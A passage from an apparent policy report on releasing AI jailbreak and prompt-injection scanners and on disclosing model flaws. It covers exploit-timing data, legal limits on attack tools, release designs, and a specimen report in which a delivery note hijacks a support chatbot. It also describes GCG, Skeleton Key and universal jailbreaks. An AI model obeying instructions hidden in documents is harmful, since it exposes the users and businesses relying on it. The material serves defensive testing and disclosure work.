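Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) did measure repairs, using data from nearly 500 organisations. Kenna, which sells software that ranks flaws by urgency, paid the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, for the analysis. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks happened 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first. Organisations did not fix those flaws any faster, taking 63 days on average in the first year, compared with 53 when the patch came first.

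Kenna also reports that, of almost 60,000 flaws made public between 2017 and 2020, 6.5% had published exploit code, 3.7% had been used in attacks, and 1.3% had both. So attackers used 20% of the flaws with published code (1.3 / 6.5), but about 2.6% of the rest (2.4 / 93.5).

That is a big difference, but it doesn't prove that the code caused the attacks. Researchers prefer to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, which criminals also prefer to attack. In some cases criminals may have been using a flaw before anyone published code for it. Kenna claims to have ruled out all other explanations for the 98 days, but it tested only three hypotheses, and neither of these was among them. The ten-day difference in repairs is also hard to interpret, because Kenna counted from the day the flaw appeared in a public list, when some of the organisations may not have had a patch to install.

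Still, both studies found that attacks start sooner after early publication, and this probably applies to language models. Attacks on them may start even faster, because anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chat box. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that attacks end sooner, but that requires somebody to act on the information. This is plausible for a hosted model with an active provider. It is much less plausible for 300 downloaded copies that nobody maintains, where publication could make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner. The numbers, such as the 98 days, shouldn't be applied to jailbreaks.

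### What criminals take from open tools

For *The OST map* (2020), Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer fingerprinted the code of open-source attack tools and searched millions of malware samples for it. Reports differ on how many tools the study covered. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) gives 80 projects and another 29 script-based tools, while ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129.

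Litvak found the open tools in use throughout the criminal world, by everyone from people who copied code without understanding it to groups working for governments. Turla, an advanced group, used Metasploit for its first break-in because so many others use it that defenders couldn't tell who was responsible if the attack failed. Criminals mostly ignored the open tools for stealing passwords, since their own forums offered better ones, and rarely used tools that took a lot of knowledge to operate.

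He therefore advised authors to make their tools complicated, or at least easy to recognise, for example by putting unusual values in the code. Making garak complicated would defeat much of its purpose, which is to let non-experts test a model. Making a scanner easy to recognise is more suitable, since a fixed list of prompts already works as a fingerprint. The maintainers could send new prompts to model providers a few weeks before release so that they can recognise them. This would catch only people who use the prompts unchanged. Hilt and Zahravi, of the security company Trend Micro, describe how attackers also wrap a well-known tool in their own code or use it as a template. To alter a prompt, an attacker might only need to ask a chatbot to rephrase it.

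Recent cases involve tools that use language models to attack other systems. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums claimed to have targeted newly announced flaws with HexStrike AI, an open-source framework that lets a model operate conventional hacking tools. Forum users exaggerate, so this is fairly weak evidence of break-ins. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, mostly with open-source testing tools. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of criminals using garak or a similar scanner against other people's chatbots. Such a case would be hard to notice, because the prompts leave no malware behind for a company like Intezer to examine.

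Researchers who build attacking systems of this kind usually release them. Happe and Cito reviewed 15 prototypes, described in 16 papers, and found that 13 discussed ethics. Ten teams released their code, and three of the other five printed example prompts. The most common justification, given for nine of the prototypes, was that defenders need to prepare. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

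Researchers can mention ethics in a paper without thinking hard about it. One team argued in its ethics section that its system could do little harm because it had only five exploits, even though it reported complete success in five of ten test networks. Happe and Cito, who wrote three of the papers they reviewed, favour openness. They recommend releasing general tools and reporting specific flaws privately. That works for a scanner's engine, but a jailbreak fits neither category. It is a specific piece of text, yet it may work on many companies' models, so there may be no single company to report it to.

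### Vetting buyers: Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike imitates an intruder who has already broken into a network. Its makers have sold it to professional testers since 2012, and Happe and Cito note that sellers of such tools often check buyers' backgrounds. Criminals obtained it anyway, mostly as pirated copies. These were usually older versions, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*. By 2020, according to Recorded Future's count, criminals were using it about as widely as Metasploit, which anyone can download for free.

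The situation improved after the owner went to court. In *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), Microsoft announced that it, Fortra (which had bought Cobalt Strike in 2020) and a health-sector security group were taking legal and technical action against the pirated copies. A US court let them pursue the servers criminals used to control the program. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* (2025) describes a police operation that reported 690 network addresses to service providers in 27 countries; 593 of the addresses (86%) had gone offline by March 2025. Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

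That is the seller's own figure, and it counts copies rather than attacks. Some criminals may have hidden their servers better or switched to free alternatives such as Sliver. Others had already tried newer commercial tools. Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* describes a malicious file that contained part of one such tool, Brute Ratel, and that none of 56 security products had flagged.

Any valuable attack library is likely to be stolen, as Cobalt Strike was, but investigators are unlikely to be able to track down the copies in the same way. They could find copies of Cobalt Strike because each one connects to a control server, which a stolen jailbreak doesn't need. The closest equivalent would be for model providers to watch for the stolen prompts and block the accounts that send them, but that wouldn't protect anyone who runs a downloaded model.

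### Between open and closed

Maintainers can also release part of a scanner, or release it to some people first. There are four main designs, and a project can combine them.

| Design | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open engine, with the strongest probes withheld | Casual use of the strongest attacks | Somebody leaks the withheld probes |
| Delayed probes | Attacks with the probe before a fix exists | Nobody fixes the weakness, or someone else publishes first |
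| Hosted service only | Scans of targets that the customer doesn't control | A customer records the prompts |
| Vetted users | Use by people who can't pass the check | Criminals steal a copy or invent a company, and honest testers are turned away |

Withheld probes stay secret only if few people have them. If each person with access has a chance q of leaking them in a given year, whether by carelessness, theft or intent, the chance of at least one leak that year among n people is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, that chance is 9.5% for 100 people and 95% for 3,000, for example ten at each of 300 companies. The real value of q is unknown, but a project that plans to share secret probes with hundreds of customers should assume the probes will leak.

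A hosted scanner exposes its attack library to customers much more than a conventional scanner does, because its attacks are readable text. An attacker can set up an endpoint, prove that they control it, order a full scan and save every prompt that arrives. No authorisation check will stop this, because the scan is authorised. Sending each customer only a few of the restricted probes would only slow the attacker. If the service chose 5 of 40 probes at random for each scan, someone who ordered 20 scans would expect to collect about 37 of the 40. It is safer to run the strongest probes only against model providers' own endpoints.

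Vetting turns away some honest applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 20 of them are criminals, and the check rejects 90% of the criminals and 10% of everyone else. It would admit two criminals and reject 98 honest testers. The 98 would probably include a lot of students, independent researchers and people from countries whose paperwork the checker can't read. Admitting two criminals instead of 20 is an improvement for a hosted service, because the operator can watch what they do and close their accounts. But if users download the library, a single criminal can leak it. Applicants can also easily invent a plausible story. The attackers in Anthropic's report told Claude that they worked for a security company.

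Delay is the easiest of the four to justify, if someone uses the time. In *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*, Tenable counted 63,862 software flaws from January 2024 to September 2025 and found public demonstration code for only 2.6%. But 56% of that code came out within seven days, so if a maintainer waits, someone else will sometimes publish first.

### When supplying a tool is a crime

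In some countries, making or supplying an attack tool can be a crime even if the maker never uses it. Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on computer crime, requires countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the person acts without right and intends someone to use it for such an offence. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise, because an offence limited to programs with no lawful use would have been too hard to prove, and one covering every program that criminals might use would have included ordinary testing tools. A separate paragraph excludes tools made or supplied for purposes such as "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

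Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, has no such exception. It is an offence to make or supply an "article" intending it to be used for computer misuse, or to supply one believing it is "likely" to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years. An article can be any program or data in electronic form, so a text file of prompts would count. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the article is widely used for lawful purposes, whether it is available through legitimate channels, and whether it was developed solely to commit offences.

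garak should be safe on all three. A maintainer's position would change if they learned that most people downloading one particular probe were using it to steal customers' data. From then on they might well believe that the next copy was likely to be misused too.

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code applies to someone who prepares an offence such as data espionage by making or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Security professionals feared that this would cover their ordinary tools, and some complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints, but explained that the section doesn't cover a tool merely because it could be used for crime. The maker must have intended it for crime, and the intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or advertising. It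 is doubtful whether a plain list of prompts counts as a "program".

All three laws depend on a further offence, usually unauthorised access to a computer or interference with it. Prompts that make a company's assistant hand over other customers' data come close to such an offence. A jailbreak that gets rude jokes out of the user's own paid account probably doesn't, even if it breaks the provider's terms. A probe's description can therefore matter legally as well as practically. For example, "Tests whether a document can redirect an assistant" describes a lawful purpose, unlike an advertisement promising other people's order records.

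### "Authorised use only"

Many security tools carry a notice that they are for authorised use only. If the tool has an Apache 2.0 licence, as garak does, the notice adds no restriction to the licence. The licence is permanent and sets no conditions on what the program is used for, though people who redistribute it must meet some conditions, such as including the licence and marking changed files. They must also pass on the notices in any notice file that comes with the program, but under the licence the contents of that file "do not modify the License".

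Someone who scans a chatbot with garak without authorisation therefore breaks computer-misuse law but not garak's licence. The notice is still worth having, partly because it is some evidence of the maintainers' intent, which matters under the British and German laws.

Maintainers who want a binding rule need a licence that ends a user's rights if they scan without permission. The maintainers could then sue such a user themselves and ask a code-hosting site to take down a criminal's copy. Fortra had these options with Cobalt Strike because the criminals' copies were pirated. NVIDIA wouldn't have them with garak, because a criminal's copy is normally licensed.

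A licence can't stop anonymous people who ignore it, and suing them costs money even when someone can find them. Copyright protects the wording of a prompt if it is long and original enough, but not the technique, so anyone may write another prompt that uses the same trick. Changing the licence now wouldn't affect the versions already released, so anyone could continue developing from the last open one.

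A licence that restricts how the scanner may be used can also deter lawful users. The Open Source Definition, which most distributors follow, doesn't allow restrictions on a program's purpose. The Debian project, which produces a version of Linux, refused to treat a widely used piece of software as free because its licence required people to use it "for Good, not Evil". Company lawyers also tend to dislike such clauses because it is hard to tell what they forbid. A restrictive licence makes more sense for a small pack of withheld probes, whose users have signed a contract anyway, than for the scanner's engine.

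### Deciding probe by probe

Maintainers don't need one rule for the whole library. For each new probe they can go through these steps:

1. Replace any harmful request with a canary or another harmless stand-in, if that still tests the weakness. The remaining steps deal with the attack method itself.
2. Measure what the probe adds. Run it and the best public attack on the same current models, with the same requests. If the public attack succeeds 12% of the time and the new one 14%, attackers gain almost nothing, and with only 100 trials each the difference could easily be chance. If the new one succeeds 60% of the time, they gain a lot.
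3. Measure what the packaging adds. Give someone without experience an hour and the public material, and see whether they can get the same result. If they can't, the probe gives unskilled attackers something new even though every part of it is already public.
4. Find out who can fix the weakness. It may be the endpoint's owner, the model's provider or the maker of a tool. Limiting what a chatbot can do counts as a fix, even if the model still falls for the attack.
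5. Estimate how soon the fix will reach most of the affected systems, and how many it will never reach.
6. Choose the most open form of release that doesn't give attackers a long head start, and record the reasons. Someone who doesn't sell the scanner, or a product that blocks the attack, should take part in the decision.

Applied to some typical probes, the steps might give these results:

| Probe | What it adds for attackers | Who can fix the weakness, and how fast | Release |
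|---|---|---|---|
| A plain canary in a delivery note | Almost nothing | The owner, often within a day, by disconnecting a tool | Publish |
| A role-play jailbreak that has been on forums for years | Nothing, except convenience | The provider, which has probably trained against it | Publish |
| A new technique that raises success from 12% to 60% on hosted models | A lot | The provider, perhaps within weeks | Give it to the provider first and publish later |
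| The same technique on downloaded models that nobody updates | A lot | Only the owners, and most won't | Publish a description and advice for owners, and withhold the automated version |
| An attack on one product's tool connection | A lot, against that product | The product's maker, perhaps within days | Report it, then publish a version check |
| Prompts that obtain usable instructions for a weapon | Possibly a great deal | The provider | Keep them with the provider and a few vetted experts |

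The fourth row is the hardest to decide. Owners who would act on a full probe lose something if the maintainers withhold it, and the maintainers can't know how many such owners there are. If the maintainers publish a description instead, those owners can at least learn that they should add a filter or change models, and an unskilled attacker gets less help than a finished program would give.

Maintainers should review all withheld probes every few months. If the same attack has since appeared on a public forum, they should release the probe, because withholding it then mainly keeps it from people who want to test their own systems.

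## How should weaknesses found by a scanner be reported and published?

Testers should report a confirmed weakness privately to whoever can fix it, give the measured failure rate, leave out the harmful output and agree on a publication date. Security researchers have handled software flaws in roughly this way for decades. The process is harder for language models because their failures are intermittent, a fix may only make them rarer, and one attack may work on many companies' models.

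### Disclosure for ordinary software

In coordinated disclosure, a tester who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker, and both publish an account of it when the maker's patch is ready. The flaw might be, for example, that a web server program crashes when someone sends it an overlong address. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT Coordination Center, 2017) describes the process as a loop in which the finder keeps working out what to do next and who else needs to know, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

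Some makers would rather not fix anything, so finders usually set a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) normally publishes 45 days after the first report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. These deadlines are customs, and *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warns other agencies that anyone who knows of a weakness "can disclose or publish the information at any time", although doing so may have legal consequences. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency bases the timing of its own disclosures on whether a mitigation (a measure that limits the harm) exists and how long the maker needs to create one.

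A published flaw usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. A full record also lists the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score. Administrators can then look up the products they run.

In July 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts published joint advice for companies that receive vulnerability reports. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends a public policy with a safe harbour, a reply within a set time, such as two or three business days, and a reporting channel separate from customer support. The channel should be separate because the furniture retailer's customer support, for example, might be the same chatbot that leaks orders. The agencies also recommend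 a security.txt file, a text file on the website that gives researchers a contact.

Two other points in the advice matter for models. The agencies ask companies to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes (repairs the maker never mentions). They also warn that embargoes, periods in which everyone keeps a flaw secret, are more likely to leak when they have many participants, and that a long embargo doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw themselves.

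### Why model flaws fit badly

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use a spam filter to explain the difficulty. Everyone expects the filter to miss some spam, so a report about one missed email is of little use, and even thousands may only add examples to the next round of training. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get any email past the filter. Most reports about models therefore need enough trials to show a tendency. A single case is enough for what they call "not-even-once" incidents, which would surely include passing one customer's address to another.

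A report also needs a standard for what counts as failure. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, and they want developers to publish that intent and scope. A developer could then dismiss complaints by writing a very narrow scope. To prevent this, Cattell and colleagues propose widening the scope when people commonly use a model in a way its developer didn't foresee, and letting an independent panel settle disputes.

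A panel to settle disputes over reports is a good idea because either side can mislead the other. A tester can pick out the worst replies, and a company can reject a valid report by claiming that the failures are within its normal error rate, which outsiders can't check. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public testing event at the 2024 DEF CON security conference that tried this approach. Participants received a document stating the model's intent and scope, wrote reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to a panel. A company that never agreed to a panel may have little reason to accept its decisions.

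Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, to include behaviour that violates an implicit policy. This definition suits scanners better, because many small companies have never written down what their chatbot may say.

It can also be unclear whom to tell. The CERT Coordination Center once issued a notice about a weakness in every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Its staff point out that telling the inventors of gradient descent would have fixed nothing, and that nobody had a list of the products that used it. Jailbreaks are a little easier to report because a few companies make most of the popular models, but nobody has a list of everyone who runs a downloaded copy.

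Finally, a weakness may have no patch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that repairs to machine-learning systems often fix only part of the problem and can make the system perform worse. It therefore recommended that disclosures emphasise mitigations and inform users as well as makers. That advice still holds, because the retailer can disconnect its refund tool in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes far longer.

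Other parts of CSET's analysis, which cites nothing later than December 2021, are out of date. It described attacks on machine learning as brittle and more useful as warnings than as threats, but developers now pay for jailbreaks that work reliably on almost any request. CSET also expected many flaws to be unique to one user's system. Thousands of applications now share the same hosted model, so they often share its flaws. CSET used both points to argue that disclosures should include working exploits more often. This is still good advice for a private report, but publishing a working exploit is riskier than it was in 2021.

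Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVEs for machine-learning systems in 2024, and Longpre and colleagues repeat that outdated count in 2026. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, that let an attacker's email make the assistant leak the recipient's data. The flaw fitted the CVE system because it was in a named product and exposed confidential data. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text fits much less well.

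### From a hit to a report

Suppose the security firm's scan of the retailer's test chatbot produces a hit. A probe hid an instruction in an order's delivery note, using a disguise the testers had not seen before. In one of five replies, the chatbot followed the instruction and joined two fragments of a canary. The testers could report this hit as follows.

1. They read the reply to make sure that the detector was right.
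2. They repeat the test in 60 new conversations and get 21 hits, or 35%. With 60 trials, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 24% to 48%. They leave out the original five replies, because they chose this prompt for having produced a hit, and counting that hit again would exaggerate the rate.
3. They run 20 conversations with the fragments in the note but no instruction, and get no hits.
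4. They replace the retailer's instructions to the model with a few neutral lines and get 18 hits in 60. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on the retailer's wording, and Anthropic, which supplies the model, should hear about it too. If the hits had disappeared, the retailer could probably have fixed the problem alone.
5. They shorten the note until removing anything more stops the attack. The result is easier to understand, and it shows the developer which part matters.
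6. They remove anything harmful from the evidence. Here there is nothing to remove, because the chatbot only printed a canary. If it had written malware, the report would state the subject and how complete the answer looked, without including the code.
7. They write down the model's exact version, the settings, the dates and the route by which their prompts reached the model.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need a report to state the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, which can affect which law applies. Claude, for example, has several model families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through a website, an API and other companies' products. But most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

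The testers also need the retailer's consent before they tell anyone else, because the finding concerns the retailer's system and the testers' contract probably makes it confidential. Settling this in the written authorisation would be simplest, because the retailer might be less willing to agree after seeing embarrassing findings.

### A specimen report

The report to Anthropic might look like this:

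```
title        Text in a delivery note can control a support chatbot
reference    2026-117-03
sent         10 November 2026, with the retailer's consent
model        Claude; full version name in attachment A
access       developer API, through the retailer's test copy
settings     English, default temperature, extended thinking off
tested       5 to 9 November 2026
behaviour    The model follows an instruction in a document that it
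             should treat only as information.
rate         21 of 60 new conversations (35%, interval 24 to 48%)
controls     0 of 20 without the instruction
             18 of 60 with neutral builder's instructions
shown        The model prints a canary. No real data, no real tools.
not shown    Whether it would also issue a refund or reveal an order.
not tested   Other developers' models; no permission to test them.
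public?      No. We know of no earlier publication.
mitigation   The retailer has disconnected the ticket tool.
evidence     Attachment B, encrypted: the shortest note that works,
             and all 140 replies
request      Please confirm receipt and tell us when to test again.
publication  Description on 8 February 2027, or earlier if fixed.
             The wording of the note stays private for now.
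contact      a named tester, with a telephone number and public key
```

The "shown" and "not shown" lines keep testers from claiming more than a printed canary can prove. An engineer who catches an exaggeration may trust the rest of the report less.

The testers may suspect that the same note would work on other companies' models, but they can't try it because they are authorised to test only Claude. They can report their suspicion and leave the other developers to test their own models.

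The two sides should agree on what would count as a fix. Suppose Anthropic changes its model and the testers then get 3 hits in 60 conversations. The rate has fallen from 35% to 5%, which is a large improvement, but an attacker who plants 20 such notes would still have a 64% chance of at least one success. A public description that gives both rates would be more accurate than one that calls the flaw fixed.

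If the developer fixes a hosted model without telling anyone, the testers may be unable to show that the flaw existed, because users often can't see which version they are using, as Cattell and colleagues note. One precaution is for testers to publish a hash of the report on the day they send it. Anthropic does this for the flaws its models find in other people's software. It lists a hash of each finding in a public ledger, and when it later publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash. Testers should add random characters to a short report before hashing it, or someone could guess the contents and use the hash to confirm the guess.

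### FLARE-AI and the choice of recipients

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google), and the rest include public databases and systems run by coordinators such as CERT/CC. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

The forms have between 7 fields, on OpenAI's bug-bounty form, and 53, on one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The number of fields is only a rough guide to what a form collects. By the team's own count, OpenAI's 7 fields cover 11 kinds of information and MITRE's 53 cover 19, presumably because one open text box can hold several answers. Other differences matter more to a tester:

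- Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's.
- Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations.
- Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients told the team that they need this to decide what to handle first.
- Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on sexual material involving children, which a reporter could break the law merely by attaching.

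Some of these details may have changed. The team examined Anthropic's form in July 2025, and in May 2026 Anthropic closed its disclosure programme and moved reports to a bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

The team then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the normal process ends and the form lists the proper authorities. Other reporters fill in six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on their earlier answers. They can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the server, or choose recipients from a suggested list. The report is machine-readable, so a scanner could fill in much of it.

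Two CERT/CC staff members co-wrote the paper, and the team designed the reports to suit CERT/CC's work on flaws that affect several companies. A tester who finds a widespread jailbreak may know of five affected developers, and CERT/CC can look for others.

FLARE-AI's reporting form is more finished than its delivery system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the tool's launch on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describing it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They estimate that without it, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. For now, reporters can write a report once, but often still have to send it to each organisation themselves. The team hasn't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The main evidence so far comes from sessions in which security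 researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. These sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options.

Easier distribution also makes leaks more likely, because each extra recipient could disclose the report. Testers should therefore send the working prompt only to organisations that can fix the flaw, and send everyone else a description. They should also check the suggested recipients before sending, because FLARE-AI preselects databases as well as developers, and a database may publish what it receives.

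### What the large developers accept

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all take reports about their AI systems, but they treat jailbreaks differently.

| Developer | What it accepts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws; injections that hijack a user's agent; harmful actions by its agents; leaks of proprietary information | Outside the public bounties; occasional private campaigns |
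| Anthropic | Security flaws, safety issues and jailbreaks, through separate channels | Welcome by email; payment only for universal ones |
| Google | Security flaws in AI products, and three of its four categories of prompt attack | Reports about forbidden content go to a separate channel |
| Microsoft | Flaws in its AI products, through an AI bounty | Its testing rules encourage attempts on the tester's own systems |

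Anthropic is the most open to ordinary jailbreak reports. It welcomes them by email under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. It also has a form for universal jailbreaks that obtain information about biological threats, and a paid programme on HackerOne for universal jailbreaks that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably gets forbidden replies whatever the request. An invitation to send reports isn't permission to test, though, and Anthropic's usage policy still requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking.

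In the safety bounty it launched in March, OpenAI (2026) is more interested in what an attack does than in what the model writes. A tester can report text that takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. A jailbreak is out of scope if it only makes the model rude or gets it to produce information that anyone could find with a search engine.

OpenAI also requires such a hijack to work at least 50% of the time. A threshold keeps its staff from investigating flukes, but 50% is too high for attacks that are easy to repeat. At the 35% rate in the specimen report, an attacker who sent ten messages would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The announcement also doesn't specify how many trials a tester needs. Six successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of anything from 31% to 83%. With 60 trials, a tester would need about 38 successes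 to be fairly sure that the true rate is above half. It would be better to ask for the success rate and the number of trials, and to judge them along with the harm and how easily an attacker can try again.

OpenAI runs private campaigns for the most dangerous subjects. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited vetted specialists to find a single prompt that would make the model answer five questions on biological safety, under a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, reply and finding. This conflicts with the joint agencies' advice against blanket agreements, but that advice concerns software flaws that customers need to know about. The public gains nothing from reading instructions for a biological weapon, but it could benefit from knowing how many testers succeeded and whether OpenAI fixed the problem. A narrower agreement would allow those facts to be published.

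Google takes complaints about forbidden content and reports of security flaws through different channels, so a tester who finds a jailbreak and a data leak may need to use both. Microsoft can treat a prompt injection like any other vulnerability, as it did with the Copilot flaw, which received a CVE and a public notice.

A moderately successful jailbreak for hate speech, for example, is awkward to report under these rules. It doesn't qualify for OpenAI's public safety bounty, and Anthropic pays for it only if it is universal. According to Zhu and colleagues, many jailbreaks end up on social media, partly because reporting channels are hard to find. The lack of a reward may also contribute.

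### When a new attack becomes a public probe

Unlike other testers, the maintainers of an open scanner publish a new attack when they add it to the tool. The attack can become public even earlier, because contributors to open-source projects usually propose changes in public, where a new probe is visible even if the maintainers later reject it. The maintainers therefore need to provide a private way to submit attacks and write instructions telling contributors to use it for anything new.

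The maintainers can release a new probe immediately, delay it until developers have had time to respond, or first release a harmless form of it.

It is reasonable to release a test immediately if the attack it checks for is already circulating, because endpoint owners then need the test more than attackers need a copy. If the attack is new, immediate release gives attackers a head start. In 2023, Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the method now known as GCG before publishing it, and then released the program that generates the attack strings. Developers could block the strings in the paper, but anyone with the program could make new ones, so a few weeks' notice could not have solved the problem.

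Delaying publication works better when developers can act in the meantime. In June 2024 Microsoft described Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that had worked on models from several companies. Before publishing it, Microsoft told the other developers and added a defence for models that it hosts. It also added the attack to its scanner, PyRIT, so that owners could test their systems. Microsoft was well placed to do this because it makes a scanner, hosts models and has contacts at the other companies. A volunteer who maintains a scanner alone would probably need CERT/CC's help.

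The right length of delay depends on how likely someone else is to publish the attack. Suppose that chance is 1% a day and the developer of a hosted model needs 30 days to add a filter. If the scanner's maintainers publish immediately, the model's users face a public attack for 30 days. If they wait 30 days, there is a 26% chance that somebody else publishes first, and users face a public attack for about four days on average. Waiting another 60 days wouldn't help these users, because the filter already protects them, and the chance that somebody else has published would rise to 60%. The 1% is a guess, but the example shows why the maintainers shouldn't automatically adopt the customary 90-day delay. For a hosted model, they could start with 30 days and extend the delay if the developer shows progress.

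Releasing a harmless form of a probe first suits only attacks whose danger lies in what the target can do. A canary probe for a new way past the model's defences still contains the method, so releasing the probe would publish the method immediately. The maintainers could instead release a configuration check, for instance one that warns when text from strangers can reach a tool that spends money.

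| Timing | Best for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Attacks that are already public | Attackers use a new method before any defence exists |
| Delayed | New methods that a developer can block | Someone else publishes first, or the developer does nothing |
| Harmless form first | Weaknesses in tools, permissions and settings | The harmless form gives away the method |

Maintainers can also announce that a weakness exists without describing the method. Anthropic once challenged the public to pass eight levels by jailbreaking a version of its model behind new defences. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats, and that four teams earned 55,000 dollars. One of the four passed every level with a universal jailbreak. An owner relying on similar defences could learn from these results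 that determined people can defeat them. Unlike a scanner's maintainers, Anthropic could study every successful prompt, because the participants were attacking its own system.

### Automatic reports

A scanner could also report its own hits, as garak does when a user turns on uploads to the AI Vulnerability Database. But the uploads include the detectors' mistakes.

In the earlier example, a scan of a well-defended target produced 616 hits, of which 126 were real. If 100 companies ran the same scan and uploaded everything, the database would receive 61,600 hits, about 49,000 of them false. Reading all of them at one a minute would take over 1,000 hours. Some of the real hits would contain prompts that still worked, and many would be duplicates, because the companies would have sent the same prompts to the same few models.

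Unreliable reports have already been a problem for open-source projects that make ordinary software. In January 2026 curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty after a flood of them, some written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI instead pays a bonus for high-quality reports in its security bounty, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI says that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it.

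Anthropic's OSS Scanner is a test of whether unreviewed reports can be good enough to send. Launched in October 2026, it uses Claude to look for security flaws in open-source code and emails its findings to the project without human review. Before the launch, penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. With a sample of 97, the true share of invalid findings could be as high as about 6%, and Anthropic acknowledges that reports can overstate severity. Even so, this is far better than the scan above, where only one hit in five was real.

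The comparison makes the code scanner look slightly better than it is, because flaws in code are easier to confirm. An engineer can run the attached exploit and watch the program crash. Help Net Security quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, as saying that a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer". A chatbot's reply doesn't crash anything, so someone has to decide whether it broke a rule, and others may disagree.

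Accurate reports can still overwhelm the people who receive them. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Between those dates, it sent between six and seven new reports for every new patch it knew of. Some of the gap should close because patches take time, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460.

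Only a project's core maintainers can enrol it in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, and they can pause the reports or leave. They can also provide a file that explains which code to test and how to rate severity, much like the policy a chatbot's owner would have to supply. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026) adds that Anthropic sets no 90-day deadline for unreviewed findings. If a person later validates one, the 90 days may start when Anthropic tells the maintainers. This is fair, because a deadline on unreviewed findings would force volunteers to spend time disproving false ones.

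A scanner for language models could follow similar rules. It should draft reports automatically, because a program records versions, settings and failure rates more reliably than a tired tester. But it should send nothing until a person has confirmed the hit, searched for earlier reports of the same flaw and approved each recipient. It should combine hits that share a cause into one report, even if they are 40 successful rewordings of the same role-play. A developer or database operator could ask for the raw hits, as open-source projects do when they enrol with OSS Scanner, and could set a weekly limit on how many they receive.
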